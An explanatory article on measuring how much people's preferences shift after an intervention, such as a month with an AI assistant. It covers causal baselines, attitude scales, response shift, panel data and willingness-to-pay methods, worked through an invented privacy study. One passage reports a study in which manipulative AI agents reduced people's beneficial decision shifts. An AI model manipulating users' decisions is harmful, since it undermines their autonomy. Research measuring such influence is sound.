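# How to measure how much a person's preferences shift after an intervention

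## What a shift in preferences is

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by an event such as a conversation, a course or a month of using a new product. Psychologists and economists measured such shifts long before chatbots existed. Companies that build AI assistants, and regulators that oversee those companies, may now want to know whether an assistant has changed what its users want, and by how much.

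In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a field, Preference Science, devoted to how AI systems change preferences. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers working with OpenAI randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily AI conversation for a month to see how their preferences changed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares moral ratings at three points across a "strict change" group, a "lenient change" group and a control group. The figures from such studies depend on what the researchers count as a preference and what they compare the change with.

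### Preferences, beliefs, attitudes and values

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, given what the person believes about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone who would rather have an assistant that forgets every chat than one that remembers them has a preference in this sense, while someone who says only that privacy is important has not compared it with anything. Franklin and colleagues use the word more widely, for any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about liking or disliking. They also note that people judge the same object differently when they rate it alone than when they compare it with an alternative, which is a reason to keep the narrower sense when measuring preferences.

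A belief is what a person takes to be true or likely, as distinct from what they want. Suppose two people both choose the assistant that remembers. One does not care who reads the chats, while the other cares a great deal but believes the company encrypts them. They make the same choice but have different preferences. If the second person learns that the chats are not encrypted, she may switch products even though what she wants has not changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a mathematical sketch of how AI systems shape human preferences, therefore gives preferences and beliefs separate variables, but separating them in real data is a further problem.

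An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something. Researchers usually record it on a survey scale. It mixes beliefs and preferences. For example, a person's low opinion of a company's data policy may reflect what she wants, what she thinks the policy allows, or both.

Values are more general than attitudes, which have a particular object, such as one company's policy. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), an experiment on chatbots and value priorities, treats values as goals that hold across situations and that matter more or less relative to one another. A person who values privacy, for example, cares about it when dealing with doctors, employers and phone makers.

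Kanwal and Tran arrange all of this in four layers. In the case of privacy, the layers might look like this:

- a short-term want, such as skipping the consent screen to get an answer now
- an instrumental goal, such as keeping a medical question away from an employer
- an identity, such as being someone who guards friends' secrets
- a value, such as holding that people should control what others know about them

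The layers can conflict, and they change at different speeds. According to Rahman and colleagues, a person's overall hierarchy of values usually changes over years, while the priorities active during a particular judgement respond to the situation. In their study, 200 US adults gave advice on real dilemmas, some after talking one through with a chatbot and others after reading a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the readers, the chatbot groups moved 0.31 to 0.43 scale points towards personal goals and away from social ones, but the difference had shrunk to near zero by the next task. Their momentary priorities shifted, but this gives little reason to think the deeper hierarchy did.

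People worry most about value drift, a gradual preference shift that concerns things the person cares about deeply and that the person did not choose. Asking people once, right after a single chat, cannot detect it.

### Rankings and gaps

To do arithmetic on preferences, economists use a utility function u, which gives each option a number. A person prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if and only if A has the higher number, u(A) > u(B).

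A user might rank three settings for an assistant's memory, from most to least preferred: delete each chat at once, keep it for 30 days, or keep it for good. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of ordinal utilities has meaning. Saying that someone's ordinal utility for deletion fell by 5 is therefore meaningless, and only a change of order counts as a shift. Ranking options this way requires that the person can compare any two of them, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people sometimes violate both conditions.

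Cardinal utility also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to temperature in degrees Celsius, where the step from 27 to 29 is the same size as the step from 41 to 43. The usual way to measure the gaps is with lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. A researcher assigns immediate deletion a utility of 1 and permanent storage a utility of 0, then asks the user to imagine a lottery that yields immediate deletion with probability p and permanent storage otherwise. The researcher looks for the p at which the user likes the lottery exactly as much as the 30-day setting. The expected utility of the lottery is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the 30-day setting has utility p.

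Suppose her answer is 0.6 before a month with the assistant and 0.8 after. The gap between deleting chats immediately and keeping them for 30 days has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, but her ranking is the same, so a measure based on rankings would show no shift.

### Preferences that people form while answering

No one can observe a preference directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "Preferences are states of mind whereas choices are actions." Researchers have only what people say (stated preferences) and what people do (revealed preferences), and both can be misleading. People may misreport what they want, or answer differently when the wording changes. Circumstances can also constrain what people do, so that their actions don't match their values, as Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. For example, an employee who uses an assistant that stores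 everything may care little about privacy, or may have an employer who doesn't allow any other assistant.

Some of this may not be ordinary measurement error, because people may have no definite preference before they answer. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews the evidence and concludes that people often form a preference while answering.

His best-known evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where gamblers saw two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first asked more for the second. This is probably because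 people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but give more weight to the odds when they choose.

Economists tried to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott tested thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the suspicion that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in later experiments with market settings that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People rarely face those conditions when they answer questions about their own privacy.

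Different methods can give very different results. In another experiment that Slovic describes, respondents chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A researcher who measured preferences by choice one month and by matching the next could therefore report a large drop in concern for saving lives, even though nobody had tried to persuade the respondents.

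Researchers disagree about how far this goes, though the disagreement is partly about words. The later book of the same title that Lichtenstein and Slovic edited makes the moderate claim that people must sometimes construct preferences on the spot, from whatever cues are available. The review *Values and preferences* objects that "constructed" has several meanings. If it means only that a preference changes with context, every preference is constructed. Slovic is referring to preferences among options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. By that standard, someone's taste in coffee is probably fairly settled, but the price she puts on the deletion of her chat logs probably isn't.

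"The true size" of a shift can mean two things. If a settled preference exists, there is one true change, and better instruments get closer to it. If people form the preference as they answer, ratings, prices and choices may each change by a different amount without any of them being wrong. In both cases, the effect of the intervention on people's answers to a fixed question, asked in a fixed way, is a narrower quantity that has a definite size. To measure it, researchers must ask everyone they compare the same question, especially since, as Rahman and colleagues note, merely asking people to reflect on their values can change the values they report. When ratings, prices and choices all move in the same direction, they are much stronger evidence of a real change in what people want than any one of them alone.

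### The shift as a causal difference

Textbooks on cause and effect like to begin with a headache. Did the pill cure it? *Identifying culture as cause* gives the standard answer: the effect of the pill on one person is the difference between two "parallel realities", one in which she takes it and one in which she does not. A preference shift has the same form. Write Y(1) for a person's preference after the intervention, on whatever measure the researchers have picked, and Y(0) for what the same person's preference would have been at the same moment without it. The shift is

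Y(1) − Y(0).

No one can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, because that person either used the assistant last month or did not. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers get around it by comparing groups, ideally formed by random assignment, to estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many people. That average can be zero even when everyone has changed, for example if half the users come to care 10 points more about privacy and the other half 10 points less.

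The definition also requires choosing a baseline, Y(0). "Without the intervention" might mean no assistant, last year's assistant or a human helper. Kanwal and Tran define influence as the distance between the average preferences that people would have under one AI policy and under a reference policy, and they deliberately leave the reference open. Minimal intervention may be a suitable reference in some settings, but for an AI tutor the fairer comparison may be a human tutor. A single product can therefore have several correct shifts, and a reported figure is incomplete without its baseline. For content feeds, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) addresses the corresponding problem of estimating what a user's preferences would have been if a different recommendation system had been in place from the start. The estimate has to begin with the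 user's initial preferences, and her history gives some evidence of these even though it was recorded under another system.

Subtracting the "before" answer from the "after" answer gives the change over time, which can differ from the shift caused by the intervention. *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research* gives two standard reasons why a single group may change without the intervention: history (outside events) and maturation (people's natural development). *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, a training study without a control group, states that its design cannot rule out history, maturation, the effect of taking the same test twice, or regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by less extreme ones).

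*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compares people who talked with neutral and manipulative AI agents. In emotional decisions, 28.2% of those who talked with the neutral agent made what the study counts as a positive shift, compared with 13.0% of those who talked with one of the manipulative agents. The rate of positive shifts was therefore about 15 percentage points lower with the manipulative agent than at baseline, though the 13.0% would look like a small benefit without that comparison.

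### An invented study of privacy

In an invented example, a company randomly assigns 500 people to use its AI assistant for a month and 500 not to use it. At the start and end of the month, everyone rates how important privacy is to them, from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, is 25 points.

| Group | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 62 | 55 | −7 |
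| No assistant | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Difference | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The estimated shift is −5 points. A company that surveyed only its users would have reported −7 and wrongly attributed to the assistant a 2-point drop that also occurred among people who didn't use it. The comparison removes those 2 points, whether they came from a quiet month for news, more casual answers in the second survey, or something else. We can't tell from the estimate whether users now want privacy less or only believe that their data is safe. The estimate is also an average, so every user may have dropped by 5 points, or a fifth of them may have dropped by 25 while the rest didn't change.

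The rating is only one way to measure the shift. There are three types of methods, and the same 1,000 people could take part in any of them.

| Family | What participants do | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude scales | Rate the importance of privacy | Scale points, or standard deviations |
| Willingness to pay and other trade-offs | State or show what they would give up for more privacy | Money, or an amount of whatever they give up |
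| Distances between rankings or utility functions | Rank or choose among options that differ in privacy and other features | A number that is zero when two rankings or utility functions agree |

The units do not convert directly into one another, but dividing an average shift by the standard deviation gives an effect size, here −5 / 25 = −0.2, which lets researchers compare a shift on a 100-point scale with one on a 7-point scale. Money is easier to interpret, but $2 a month is a larger sacrifice for a poor user than for a rich one. A distance between two sets of preferences can cover many options at once, but it has no sign, so researchers still have to look at the rankings to see whether privacy went up or down.

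## Attitude scales and repeated surveys

The 0-to-100 rating in the privacy study is the simplest kind of attitude scale, with a single question. Researchers usually prefer to ask several questions, called items, and average the answers, so that one misread question does less damage. The company might use four, each answered from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely):

- I want to decide who can read what I write.
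- I would accept a slower assistant if it kept my chats private.
- I mind when a company keeps my messages.
- I don't care if strangers know my habits.

The company subtracts each answer to the last item from 100, so that a high number always means more concern. Reversing the wording of one item also exposes people who agree with everything. All four items measure what users want, whereas an item such as "My chats are safe" would measure a belief.

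### Combining the items

The choice of items used to measure a value can affect the result. Two teams used the same Dutch survey, in which people rate items such as "freedom" and "wisdom" as guiding principles in their lives. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, counted freedom towards self-direction (independent thought and action) and wisdom towards universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, did the reverse. Leijen and colleagues found that self-direction became more important over time in all but the oldest generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu found no average change in it. The teams also used different samples and statistical models, so the choice of items may not fully explain the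 difference.

An average can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a survey of 80,814 people in which older respondents valued respect more than younger ones did, but valued behaving properly less. Both items count towards the broader score for conformity, where the two differences cancelled out. The company should therefore look at each item as well as the average.

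Some people rate everything as important. To correct for this, both Dutch teams subtracted each person's average rating from their rating of each value. The result measures the value's relative importance, which is closer to a preference than the raw rating is. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that people rated every value lower when unemployment was higher. If the company asks about speed, price and accuracy as well as privacy, it can check whether privacy has become less important relative to the others or whether users care less about all four. But each person's adjusted scores always add up to zero, so when one rises, others must fall, even if the person cares about them as much as before.

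### Same people or new people

The company asks its questions before the month begins, when it ends, and at a follow-up some months later. The follow-up matters because a shift may not last. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study of Finnish adolescents who attached more importance to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to their earlier level. If the assistant group averages 58 and the other group 60 six months after the privacy study, the shift has shrunk from −5 to −2.

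A panel survey returns to the same people, while a repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample each time. Cross-sections can follow a population for decades, but they can't show which people changed. In 1972, over 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) recount in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that this view was so rare three decades later that the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, dropped the question. Cross-sections alone can't show how many people changed their minds and how many died and were replaced by younger people with other views.

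Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can distinguish individuals changing their minds from younger generations replacing older ones. US opinion on both gay marriage and legal marijuana shifted considerably in the years before Kiley and Vaisey's study. They found that many individuals had changed their views on gay marriage, while the change on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement.

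The same problem can arise within a month. Because assignment was random, the company could estimate the average effect by surveying a new sample from each group at the end. To see whose answers changed, it needs each person's earlier answers, and even then some of the change is noise.

One weakness of panels is that people drop out. Leijen and colleagues kept only the 1,599 people who had answered in all seven waves (rounds of the survey). They made up 24% of the original sample and were on average about four years older than that sample. Dropout does the most harm when the intervention causes it. If the assistant alarms some users about privacy and they quit both the product and the survey, the remaining users will seem less worried about privacy than the full group would have been.

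Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change the answers. Kiley and Vaisey describe people who form firmer views because a survey made them think, and people who repeat an old answer to seem consistent. A control group that takes the same surveys helps account for the first effect. But if people in both groups repeat their old answers, a real shift will look smaller than it is.

### From ratings to an effect size

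In the privacy study, a mean shift of −5 points and a standard deviation of 25 gave an effect size of −0.2. An effect size depends on how varied the sample is. Privacy campaigners would probably give similar, high ratings. If their standard deviation were 10, the same 5-point drop would give an effect size of −0.5, although the campaigners had moved no further than ordinary users. Vague questions add random variation to the answers, which brings the effect size closer to zero. Researchers should therefore report the shift in points and the standard deviation alongside the effect size.

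The ends of the scale also distort the measured shift. Suppose a course on data protection would raise everyone's concern by 10 points. Someone who starts at 96 can rise by only 4, so the mean shift comes out too small. But when many people score near 100, the standard deviation shrinks too, which makes the effect size larger, and the two errors rarely cancel exactly.

A midpoint rating of 50 may mean moderate concern, no opinion or a question that the person didn't understand. If a month with the assistant leaves people unsure what they think, worried people at 90 and unworried people at 10 may all move to 50, and the average may not change. Averages also treat all steps of the same length as equal. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) point out in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* that their own method also treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree"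 like one from "disagree" to "agree", which may not be reasonable. Plotting all the answers at each wave makes these problems easier to spot.

### The persuasion rate

When the outcome is a yes-or-no action, economists often use the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use it to compare studies in settings as different as advertising and the recommendations of financial analysts. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and would not have acted that way already:

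persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, eT and eC are the shares who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would take the action without any message.

Suppose that at the end of the privacy study, 46% of the assistant group and 40% of the other group choose to let a company store their chats permanently. If everyone in the assistant group used the assistant and nobody else did, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.06 / 0.60 = 10%. This means the assistant persuaded a tenth of the people who would not otherwise have chosen storage. If the shares had been 96% and 90%, the same 6-point gap would have given a rate of 60%, because only 10% of people were left to persuade.

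If only 80% of the assistant group used the assistant, the formula gives 100 × (0.06 / 0.80) / 0.60 = 12.5%. This corrected figure can be wrong. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal rate as the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it, and shows that the usual measure often overstates this rate.

For example, suppose people who ignore the assistant also tend to leave their settings alone, and 80% of them would have permanent storage anyway. For the overall share to be 40%, only 30% of the people who used the assistant would have chosen permanent storage without it. That leaves 70% of them to persuade, not 60%, so the persuasion rate among that 70% is 7.5 / 70, or about 11%, provided the assistant turned nobody away from permanent storage.

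### When people use the scale differently

All these calculations assume that a rating of 60 means the same thing in both surveys. Health researchers have often found reason to doubt this, because patients may judge their lives by different standards after an illness or a treatment. They call this response shift. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* distinguishes three main types:

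- recalibration, a change in a person's internal standard, such as how bad "severe" is
- reprioritisation, a change in what matters most to the person
- reconceptualisation, a change in what the person takes a word to mean, as when patients come to see physical symptoms as part of depression

Researchers who study preferences are looking for changes in priorities, so reprioritisation is not an error in their work. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes a way to detect it by testing whether the influence of each part of life on a person's overall rating changes over time. The company could ask users to rate the assistant overall and to rate its privacy and speed. If the privacy rating has less influence on the overall rating after a month, users may have come to care less about privacy.

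Recalibration is a harder problem. A user might begin the month thinking of a leaked home address as a serious loss of privacy, and rate her concern at 62. During the month she tells the assistant about her health and her marriage, and realises how much worse a leak could be. A rating of 100 now means more extreme concern to her, so she rates herself at 55, though she would still refuse the same requests for data. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains that self-reports have no external standard of known accuracy, so each respondent is their own standard. The control group doesn't solve the problem, because its members did not have the experience that changed her standard.

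The usual remedy is the then-test. At the end of the month, users rate their concern as it is now, and straight afterwards rate again how concerned they were at the start. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* sets out the reasoning: people who give both ratings at about the same time should apply the same standard to both, so the difference between them should be free of recalibration. The results might look like this:

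| Group | Start | Start, rated again at the end | End | Usual change | Then-test change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 62 | 58 | 55 | −7 | −3 |
| No assistant | 62 | 62 | 60 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | 0 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −1 |

On this reading, the assistant lowered users' concern by 1 point, and the other 4 points are recalibration. But this is right only if users accurately remember how they felt a month ago. Someone who thinks of herself as consistent may assume she always felt as she does now, which would hide a real shift. Users who expect technology to change people may instead recall a bigger change than there was.

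*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* studied patients after knee ligament surgery. It acknowledges that its then-test figures probably mix recalibration with recall error, and that no valid method exists to separate them. It treats only discrepancies of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale as meaningful, a threshold twice the size of the whole shift in the privacy study.

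Interviews haven't settled how common response shift is either. *Response shifting* reviews 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods. All of them inferred that response shift had occurred, but ten noted possible alternative explanations. The then-test is probably most useful as a warning. If it gives about the same shift as the ordinary comparison, recalibration is less of a worry. If the two disagree, as here, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale, such as what they choose or what they would pay.

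### When the items change their meaning

A scale has measurement invariance if its items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way at each wave. Researchers test for this with a statistical model of each answer:

answer to an item = intercept + loading × underlying concern + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when underlying concern rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying concern is at the model's zero point. Researchers first check that the same items belong together at every wave. They then constrain the loadings to be equal across waves, and after that the intercepts. If the model fits the answers clearly worse after either constraint is added, at least one item has changed its relation to the attitude. Comparing average scores across waves requires equal loadings and equal intercepts.

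Suppose that, relative to the control group, the assistant group's answers to three of the four privacy items fall by 1 point, while answers to "I mind when a company keeps my messages" fall by 17. The average still falls by 5. But users may now take "messages" to mean requests for recipes rather than letters to friends. The test would probably flag this item, because its answers fell much further than a general loss of concern could explain. The company could then drop the item and report a shift of −1, or keep it and investigate what users had in mind.

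Smallenbroek and Stanciu ran such a test on their Dutch data, holding loadings and intercepts equal across waves, and confirmed invariance for the four values they measured with at least three items. Their scales for stimulation, hedonism and self-direction had too few items to test (one or two each), so the evidence that those scales kept their meaning is weaker.

The test also can't detect recalibration that is the same on every item, because all the answers then fall together, as they would if users really cared less. A scale can therefore pass the test and still be affected by response shift.

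The wording of a survey question can stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. Of all the items Kiley and Vaisey studied, confidence in the leadership of the executive branch of the US government had the strongest signs of lasting change, but only in the panel in which a new president took office between the first two waves. People in that panel were rating a different administration after the first wave. Questions about "your AI assistant" carry the same risk if the company updates the model during the study.

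### How often attitudes durably change

To judge whether a measured shift is unusual, it helps to know how much people's attitudes change in ordinary life. Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adds whatever is new, and the change persists. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, and anything new moves her away from it only temporarily. If she answers 60 in the first wave and 50 in the second, active updating predicts 50 for the third wave, and settled dispositions predict 55, the average of the two. Kiley and Vaisey combined the accounts in one equation:

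expected answer 3 = α + φβ × answer 2 + (1 − φ)β × answer 1

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third. The key quantity, φ, is the relative weight of the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and gets closer to 1 the more people update their views.

"Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data" (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyzes 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of US adults between 2006 and 2014. Each panel was interviewed three times over four years. The paper estimates φ, the weight of a person's second answer relative to their first in predicting their third. A φ of 0.5 means both answers predict the third equally well, as expected if people vary around a stable opinion, while a φ near 1 suggests that changes last. Most values fell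 between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the items showed no evidence of updating.

One example is a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 (11%) changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of those people, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. A researcher who ran only two surveys and counted everyone who switched would have reported that 11% changed.

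Lasting change was more common on some subjects than others. There was evidence of it on all six items about gay rights, at a time when US political leaders were changing their positions. On several items, only adults aged 30 or younger made lasting changes. Changes of political party were more likely to last than changes of ideology.

Measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, so the method may miss some real updating. A shift that moves everyone in the same direction changes α but not φ, so if an assistant made all its users slightly less private, the method would not count that as updating.

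Vaisey and Kiley returned to the same data with models that allow for changes in the average. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars.

The main dissenter is Lersch (2023), who argues in *Change in personal culture over the life course* that short panels miss slow change. Lersch used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, and fitted a model in which each person's responses could rise or fall steadily over the years at their own rate. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best for 297 of the measures, and the settled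 model for 112. They also note that the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. Edelmann and colleagues suggest asking how much people change instead of whether they do. For 609 items, they set aside random fluctuation and calculated how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the study rather than from lasting differences between people. The median share was 9.4%, and it never exceeded 26%. If the effect size of −0.2 in the privacy study persisted, it would equal almost thirty years of ordinary change at the rate Lersch found. If it faded, it would be a temporary fluctuation of the kind common in these panels.

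### Long-run evidence on basic values

One might expect values to change even less than attitudes. Most research on values uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, in a circle with conflicting values opposite each other.

Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch respondents from 2008 to 2020. For each value, they calculated how closely people's rank order in one wave matched their rank order in another. The correlation averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the mismatch was already present after one year, which suggests measurement error or brief fluctuation. If steady change were the main cause, the correlation should have fallen much further over the next eleven years. The youngest generation, whose average age was 21 at the start, changed most, with a twelve-year correlation of 0.34.

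Smallenbroek and Stanciu used a larger sample from the same panel, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over eleven years, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction did not change significantly on average. About half the variation in scores was within individuals, which the researchers take as evidence against the idea that values are fixed by early adulthood. But individual time trends explained only about 1% to 2% of the total variation, so much of the variation within individuals may be noise.

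*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's values change during adulthood. The study covered 242 German peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and 7,833 members of the general population over 26 years. In both groups, conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) became more important with age, and self-enhancement values (achievement and power) became less important. Among the activists, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8.

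The activists' openness to change averaged 4.76 in 1999, when they were about 28. It fell to 4.58 over the next ten years and was back at 4.76 in 2017. Surveys in 1999 and 2017 alone would have shown no change.

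## Willingness to pay and other trade-offs

A rating has no natural unit. If a user's concern for privacy falls from 62 to 55, no one can say how much privacy seven points represent, or whether another user's seven points are the same size. A trade-off measures how much someone wants a thing by what she would give up to get it, so the result is in dollars, minutes or whatever else she gives up. If the trade is real, she also loses something by giving a careless or flattering answer. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), an experiment on what people would pay for AI-written text, attributes the poor record of survey ratings in predicting behaviour to respondents having nothing to lose by such answers.

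In the privacy study, the company could offer all 1,000 participants a private mode for a messaging app they already use. The app normally keeps chats permanently, and the private mode deletes them immediately. The offer has to be for a product both groups use, because people without the assistant have no reason to pay for a privacy setting on the assistant. Everyone should also read the same description of who can see stored chats, so that differences in what people believe about access affect the answers less.

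A person's willingness to pay for the private mode is the amount w that would leave her exactly as well off with it as without it. If m is her monthly income and u is her utility function, then

u(private mode, m − w) = u(no private mode, m).

Researchers have three common ways of finding w.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Simply asking for a price doesn't work well. A user who expects to pay whatever she names has a reason to name less than the private mode is worth to her. If she knows she won't have to pay, she has little reason to think hard. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that avoids both problems. Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021), in *Testing willingness to pay elicitation mechanisms in the field*, set out its steps:

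1. The participant states the most she would pay, W.
2. The researcher draws a price, P, at random.
3. If W is at least as high as P, she buys at price P. Otherwise she buys nothing and pays nothing.

Her bid determines whether she buys, but has no effect on the price. Suppose the private mode is worth $6 a month to her. Compared with bidding $6, a higher or lower bid makes a difference only when the price falls between that bid and $6, and then it leaves her worse off. If she bids $8 and the price is $7, she pays $1 more than the mode is worth to her. If she bids $4 and the price is $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off.

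However, a small mistake costs her very little. If every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, her average gain from bidding W is (6W − W²/2) / 10. That is $1.80 if she bids her true value of $6, $1.75 if she bids $5 or $7, and $1.60 if she bids $4 or $8. She therefore has little financial incentive to work out her true value precisely.

The procedure also fails if the participant can find out or influence the price. Goethe tried something similar in 1797, when he asked a publisher to bid for a new poem and left his minimum price with his lawyer in a sealed letter. If the bid was above the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum. But the lawyer told the publisher the minimum, so Goethe never learned how much the publisher valued the poem. Burchardi and colleagues guarded against this by printing the prices on scratchcards, which participants scratched only after an interviewer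 had written down and photographed their bids.

Researchers can test whether people bid honestly by auctioning something with a known value. Burchardi and colleagues offered 200 people in rural Uganda a voucher that they could immediately exchange for 1,400 shillings, about 30% of a day's farm wage. About 86% made the best possible bid.

A laboratory experiment in Germany had a very different result. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 people a virtual object and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. One group knew that keeping the object would earn them 60 units of experimental money, and the other knew it would earn them 30. Only 13% of the first group and 5% of the second named the best price, and most people asked for too much. Späth's instructions were short and had no examples, whereas the Ugandan participants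 answered comprehension questions and could then revise their bids. This may explain much of the difference, especially since people who spent longer reading Späth's instructions did better.

Späth still recommends the procedure for comparisons, because people asked for more on average when the object was worth more (73.15 units, against 54.27). But the averages differed by only 18.88 units, when the true difference was 30. With instructions like these, the company would probably notice that users had come to value privacy less, but it could understate the fall by more than a third.

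Even a participant who fully understands the procedure may not know what the product is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI predicting demand for a model that consumers haven't used yet. Finding out how useful the model would be takes effort, and the usual procedure doesn't give people enough reason to do it. The paper proposes also having each person predict the average bid before bidding, with a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is large enough, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to one another, so the errors cancel out in the average. This works for the average value but not for some other figures, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

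The privacy study has a similar problem. After a month with the assistant, users may have learned how much they confide in writing, while the control group has not. The difference between the groups' final bids could then come partly from users knowing better what the private mode does for them.

### Price lists

Many people find it easier to answer yes or no than to name a figure. With a price list, the researcher asks whether the participant would buy at each of a series of prices, then picks one price at random and carries out the participant's choice at that price. Honest answers are best because they don't affect which price is picked.

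| Monthly price | Start of the month | End of the month |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Yes | Yes |
| $3 | Yes | Yes |
| $5 | Yes | No |
| $7 | No | No |
| $9 | No | No |

The list shows only that this user's willingness to pay was between $5 and $7 at the start and is now between $3 and $5. If it had fallen only from $6.00 to $5.70, her answers would have been the same both times. In a large group, a change that small would alter the answers of some people who started close to $5 or $7, so the average can still reveal it. Closer prices also help, but they make the list longer and more tedious.

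Some people give inconsistent answers, such as refusing to buy at $3 but agreeing at $7. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022), in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, cite a survey of price-list studies in which 17.1% of observations contained inconsistencies. Dropping these people would bias the results if they differ from everyone else. Jack and colleagues instead use a statistical model in which everyone makes some errors, and estimate the size of the errors along with the average willingness to pay. They warn against using price lists to calculate individual values when errors are common. The company could therefore report how far the average had moved, but it shouldn't use a single list to identify which users had changed.

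The order of the rows can also matter. In an experiment in South Africa, Jack and colleagues found a large difference between ascending and descending lists, and they recommend showing each order to a random half of the participants. Anderson, Harrison and colleagues, in *Valuation using multiple price list formats*, had found that valuations were fairly precise and held up across different framings of the list. The two studies used different groups of people and different products, so it's safest to randomise the order.

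Burchardi and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between price lists and open bids. They also mention one study in which people were willing to pay more with a single take-it-or-leave-it price than under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and another in which the two methods gave closer results. The company should therefore use the same method in both surveys.

### Discrete choice experiments

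In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features. One question might offer a private messaging app for $4 a month or a free one that keeps every chat. Other questions would change the price, and could also vary the speed or design. Participants never have to name a price, and the researcher's interest in privacy is less obvious.

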